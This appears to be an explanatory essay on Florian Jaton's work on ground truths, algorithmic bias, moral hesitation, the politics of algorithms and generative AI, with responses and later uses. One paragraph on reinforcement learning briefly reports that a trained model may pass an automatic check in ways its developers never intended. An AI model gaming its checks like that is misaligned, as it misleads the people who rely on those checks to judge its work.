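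The teams' lists in TESLA differed in length by a factor of 2,000, so the organisers made them comparable by looking only at the top of each. Fragments from different patients and cancers became comparable once the same tests had given each a yes or no result. Only then could anyone measure how well a company's algorithm did against a university's. In the saliency study, Jaton had called algorithms "not commensurable" when their ground truths had different targets. Removing that obstacle can take work like TESLA's, and people may have to ignore things such as the poor condition of a patient's T-cells.

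The case also helps explain the quotation marks. Only some teams used what one interviewee called "fancy machine learning tools", but Jaton remarks that "today we would call" all of the teams' methods AI algorithms. The competition scored each team's list without regard to how the team had produced it. But commensuration is far older and more widespread than AI. Teachers do it when they mark essays out of twenty, so the idea describes how people come to compare and rank such algorithms better than it explains what is distinctive about them.

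## Jaton's views on bias, generative AI and the politics of algorithms

Critics often ask developers to remove bias from their algorithms. Jaton thinks many developers cannot take this demand seriously, because in their field a program without bias is useless. In *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (2021), he prefers to ask which biases the developers have chosen and how much thought they gave to the choice.

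### Why a program needs bias to learn

The argument comes from a 1980 report by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who used "bias" for any basis on which a program prefers one rule to another when both fit its examples. Suppose a program has to sort objects by three yes-or-no features. There are eight possible kinds of object, and someone has supplied the right answer for six of them. Four rules fit those six answers, because each of the two remaining kinds could be a yes or a no. For either kind, two rules give yes and two give no, so a program with no reason to prefer any of the rules has no basis for choosing an answer. Mitchell concluded that such a program would do no better on new cases than "if it simply stored all the training instances" and looked them up.

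Jaton therefore calls a bias-free learning algorithm "an oxymoron" and holds that ground truths supply much of the bias. But Mitchell's definition covers only what a program relies on beyond its training examples, such as a preference for simple rules. In the case above, the six answers are the ground truth, and the bias is whatever the program uses to decide the other two. The program needs both, but Mitchell's argument does not show that labels are a kind of bias. His argument applies better to the earlier decisions that Jaton also counts as ground-truthing, such as which three features to record.

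People who complain about biased algorithms usually mean that the algorithms treat some groups unfairly. Jaton agrees that such harms "must be fiercely criticized and combated". The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, separates the meanings of "bias" and argues that statistical bias can lead to bias that matters morally.

One of Jaton's examples is research by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. Jaton says the algorithm rated Black patients as riskier than White ones, but the researchers found that it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care, and less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White ones. Despite Jaton's error, the case supports his approach. A general instruction to remove bias would not have helped the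 developers identify what to change, but they might have found the problem by asking whether cost was a good measure of illness.

### Algorithms that learn without labels

Jaton argues that unsupervised algorithms, which look for patterns in data that nobody has labelled, still depend on ground truths, partly because researchers need ground truths to prove that an algorithm works. Many researchers had hoped that these algorithms would save the expense of labelling and keep out the labellers' habits and prejudices.

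Jaton gives the example of an algorithm by Pengpeng Liu and colleagues, whose paper was a finalist for the best paper award at a leading computer vision conference in 2019. The algorithm estimates optical flow, which is how far and in which direction each point in a video moves between one frame and the next. It learned from unlabelled video, but Liu and colleagues scored it against existing ground truths, Sintel and KITTI, which record the correct movements. The main score is the average distance between where the algorithm puts each point and where the ground truth puts it. The algorithm beat the others in the comparison on all but one of the tests. Jaton argues that different benchmarks would have led researchers to different algorithms, even though the algorithms never learned from the labels.

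This is plausible, since researchers keep adjusting an algorithm until it scores well. But Jaton describes such benchmarks as containing "human-produced labels", which does not fit Sintel or KITTI. Sintel comes from a computer-animated film, so the software that drew the frames also supplies the movements. KITTI's movements come from laser measurements taken from a car. People chose the film, the roads and the scoring method, but nobody had to judge where each point went, so there is little room for the disagreements that made saliency so hard to measure.

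Jaton's other reason concerns how people use unsupervised algorithms. Anja Bechmann and Geoffrey Bowker, who had sat on Jaton's thesis jury, described applying one to Facebook data to find the topics users wrote about. They had to decide how many topics to look for, how to clean the data, and what to call the resulting groups of words. They had no list of correct answers, so they judged the results by their own research question. Jaton therefore prefers the term "ground-truthing practices" for any work people do to establish that an algorithm's results are correct.

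With the broader term, Jaton's claim covers almost every algorithm but is less informative, because anyone who uses a tool has some idea of what a good result would be. It is more interesting to learn that twelve people drawing rectangles determined what counts as correct for an algorithm than that its users had a purpose in mind.

### Morality as hesitation

If developers cannot avoid choosing biases, they can at least choose them carefully. Jaton calls the confident defence of general values such as fairness "moralism". He considers it important but insufficient, noting that one review had counted 84 sets of ethical principles for AI. He bases a different idea of morality on the "genuine options" described by the American philosopher William James. In Jaton's version, these are choices that people must make on the spot and that lead to different futures. For Jaton, people act morally when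 they notice such a choice, hesitate, and investigate together what depends on it.

A team might, for example, treat a crowdsourcing company as a convenient way to get labels. Once someone asks who the workers are and what they earn, the team can no longer treat the company as only a means and has to examine it. Jaton thinks that competition to publish and innovate discourages teams from stopping to do this.

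He proposes to record such moments on a "techno-moral graph" with three axes:

- Problematization covers how the team defined the problem.
- Databasing covers how it collected, cleaned and organised the data.
- Labeling covers how it defined and obtained the targets.

Each documented hesitation adds one point to its axis, and a larger shape on the graph means more morality. The saliency project would have scored on all three axes, for its debates about faces, the basketball photograph and rectangles. Jaton admits that the proposal is speculative and may look bureaucratic. It would require "dedicated moral secretaries" to keep the records.

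The number of documented doubts is a poor measure of morality. A company that documents fifty doubts about its labels and then sells a system for tracking dissidents would score higher than one that refuses the contract at once. If regulators or customers rewarded high scores, teams would also have a reason to record trivial doubts. Jaton insists that the graphs mean nothing without the documents behind them, which partly addresses the problem of trivial doubts, but a company could still score well while selling a harmful system. The records would be more useful than the score because outsiders could see which alternatives a team had considered and rejected.

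The article also sets aside reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. This is now a serious gap, because the method is central to training the leading AI models. Part of the method fits Jaton's framework well, since developers often base the score on people's judgements of which of a model's answers is better, and somebody has to choose those people. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, recall that OpenAI's researchers used 40 contractors to adjust a version of GPT-3 and warned that these contractors were "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect.

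In other cases the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Nobody lists the correct outputs in advance, so there is no dataset of targets to inspect. One can still ask who wrote the check, as Jaton would. But a model may find a way to pass that its developers never intended, and studying their choices will not necessarily reveal it. Someone has to examine how the trained model behaves, which the three axes do not cover.

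### Why algorithms are hard to fight over

Jaton's graph is a tool for developers. In *Politicizing Algorithms by Other Means*, Jaton and his former thesis director Dominique Vinck consider what everyone else can do. They begin with a loop described by the sociologist Malte Ziewitz, in which people say that algorithms are powerful and need regulation, then find them too obscure to regulate, which makes them seem even more powerful.

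To explain why the loop continues, Jaton and Vinck use Bruno Latour's idea that an issue can be political in five ways:

1. Something new, such as Louis Pasteur's microbes, changes how people live together.
2. The people it affects become a public and raise it as an issue.
3. They divide into allies and adversaries and fight over who should decide.
4. Governments deal with it through debate, law and administration.
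5. It becomes a routine that still has power over people, though few think of it as political.

An issue can move among these in any order. Latour's example is the shape of the seawalls in New Orleans, which engineers had settled as a routine matter. After Hurricane Katrina it became a public issue, and then part of a dispute about whether the president could protect the country's citizens.

According to Jaton and Vinck, algorithms never went through a stage of open conflict. Critics warned of discrimination and secrecy, and legislators went straight to drafting rules. In the United States, a 2019 bill would have made large companies assess the effects of their automated decisions, but it did not get past committee. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act relied heavily on companies assessing themselves. Jaton and Vinck compare algorithms to soap slipping through regulators'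 hands. The EU adopted a revised act in 2024, so their criticism of the act's details applies only to the draft.

Jaton and Vinck blame the missing conflict on the "ontological thinness" of algorithms, meaning that the accepted description of an algorithm mentions very few things. The textbook definition brings to mind code and data, but not the people who chose the problem, labelled the data or paid for the work. Jaton and Vinck also ask who the adversaries would be, given that bias is part of every learning algorithm, most people use the big technology companies' products every day, and researchers have more than twenty competing statistical definitions of fairness.

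Jaton and Vinck propose two kinds of research as a remedy. Historians could trace how the textbook definition became the standard one, which Jaton and Vinck say nobody has yet done in full. Ethnographers could describe everything that goes into particular algorithms, and the article ends with an example of this, extracts from Jaton's diary in the image-processing laboratory. The extracts cover the crowdworkers, the doctoral students' need for citations, the conference's sponsors (Google, Facebook and Microsoft) and the polluting computers that large models require. BJ, from the saliency project, complains that reviewers reward high scores on bad ground truths, so researchers produce "good algorithms that solve bad problems".

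The diary mentions about 300 crowdworkers and a budget of around €1,000, or a little over €3 each, whereas Jaton's earlier account of the fieldwork had thirty workers for about $950. The difference matters because the article presents underpaid labour as a possible cause for political action.

Protesters, like journalists and courts, can sometimes do without such descriptions. In August 2020, British school leavers protested against an algorithm that had set their exam grades, chanting words that are also the title of Stinson's paper. The government abandoned the grades within days. The protesters knew who had made the decision and how it had harmed them. Jaton and Vinck could answer that this was an unusually simple case, with one public body and one set of results. Their approach may help more where many organisations share responsibility.

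Even there, a longer list of participants can make it harder to decide whom to oppose. Jaton and Vinck draw little on the diary when they suggest opposing camps such as "technological capitalists" and "terrestrial activists". BJ's complaint is better evidence for their method. It shows a possible conflict within computer science, between young researchers and the reviewers who control their careers, that outsiders would probably not have noticed. Jaton appears to have published no statement on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.

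### Whether algorithms retrieve or create

Jaton wrote about generative AI in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, a one-page essay published in Issues in Science and Technology in the winter of 2024. He accepts that these systems learn mostly from unlabelled data, but argues that they are still "thoroughly dependent on ground truths", because developers evaluate them with human-made targets and combine them with algorithms that learned from labels. He wants social scientists to work with computer scientists to describe how this happens, so that the public can hold developers to account.

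His example is an image generator, which he says combines an unsupervised "diffusion" algorithm with a supervised one that removes noise. In a standard diffusion model, these are the same algorithm. Developers add random noise to pictures and train the model to remove it. Nobody has to label the noise, because the computer added it. The captions that link pictures to words would have been a better example, because people wrote many of them.

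The essay's boldest claim is that algorithms "do not create so much as retrieve" what people have already supplied and defined, though they may repurpose it. AI proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026 are a hard test of this claim. One of these problems was a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. It concerns a type of formula that one can picture as a dial wired to on-off switches. The conjecture holds that if the dial's reading varies enough, at least one switch must have a noticeable effect on it, however many switches there are. This implies that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need.

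The start-up PSI reports in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Human experts have since read and understood the proof, according to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). Some researchers had built their whole research programmes around the problem without solving it, so the system had no existing proof to retrieve.

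Jaton could reply that people had supplied nearly everything else. Aaronson and Ambainis had stated the problem precisely, and PSI acknowledges that the proof builds on ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. People also wrote Lean, including its rules for what counts as a proof. On this reading, the system found something that fitted a description people had already given, which is close to what Jaton means when he says algorithms retrieve what people have "defined".

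This is his best available reply, but it also applies to human mathematicians, who work on other people's problems, borrow their ideas and follow shared rules of proof. If that makes the system's work retrieval, then most human mathematics is retrieval too.

The reply also overlooks a difference between a proof checker and a ground truth. A ground truth is a list of answers, so software that finds a face the labellers missed is penalised. Lean contains no such list, so it can accept a proof that nobody had thought of, even one whose result contradicts what experts expect. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who had been extremely confident that it was 2.

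Jaton wrote the essay almost three years before these proofs. His claim still describes a face detector well, and people still decide what counts as success in mathematics. But "retrieve" doesn't accurately describe what a system does when it proves a result that nobody had been able to prove.

*How to Build Less Biased Algorithms*, a reply to Jaton, appeared in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2024. In it, a University of Zurich researcher who had studied AI for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease agreed with him and developed the point about evaluation, arguing that an algorithm's reported accuracy depends on the ground truth its developers tested it on and so may not hold in a clinic. The researcher also called for studies of how developers use ground truths in each case, as well as how they make them.

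### Who has taken up these ideas

Jaton's ideas reached machine-learning researchers directly in July 2026, when the International Conference on Machine Learning included the position paper by Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff. They adopt Jaton's definition of ground truths and add evidence of how much the choices behind them matter. In one project, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was right 74 percent of the time. When the researchers merged these into five types, a new model was right 92 percent of the time. Which model is better depends on whether the people planning a rover landing need the finer distinctions.

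Another example is a well-known collection of handwritten digits. In the 1990s its makers shrank the images from 128 pixels across to 28 because computers were slow. Researchers have since trained thousands of programs that can only read digits of that size.

Högberg and colleagues recommend that researchers build several ground truths for the same problem, compare the results and document their choices. This approach is more practical than Jaton's graph because it measures how much a choice changes the outcome instead of counting how often people hesitated over it. They concede that it means extra work and expense. It is too early to tell whether many researchers will follow their position paper.

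Social scientists have also applied Jaton's ideas to new cases. For the 2025 article *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, Högberg interviewed 15 researchers in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands who develop medical AI. The researchers judged ground truths by several standards, including the quality of the experts' judgements, the age of the data and its technical properties. This suggests that developers think about the weaknesses of their data more than published papers show, although interviews are better evidence of what people say about their work than of how they do it.

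Jaton's account is harder to apply to synthetic data, which a computer generates to imitate real observations. Offenhuber's 2025 conference talk, *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, describes researchers who train models on artificial brain scans because real scans of rare tumours are scarce. Sometimes an AI model also produces the labels, so the ground truth refers only to another machine's output. Offenhuber still finds Jaton's account useful, because developers design such data around the result they want. But an ethnographer may find that nobody labelled the data by hand, and would then have to study the people who chose the generating model and decided to trust it.

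Fewer people use Jaton's ideas than this list suggests. Charlotte Högberg wrote the article on medical AI and is also the first author of the position paper. Jaton helped to organise the September 2026 conference panel on ground truths, so it is not independent evidence of his influence. But in their call for papers, Tempini and colleagues asked for new theories and other ways of checking AI systems, not just further proof that ground truths depend on human choices. They argued that systems built on today's ground truths often fail when circumstances change.
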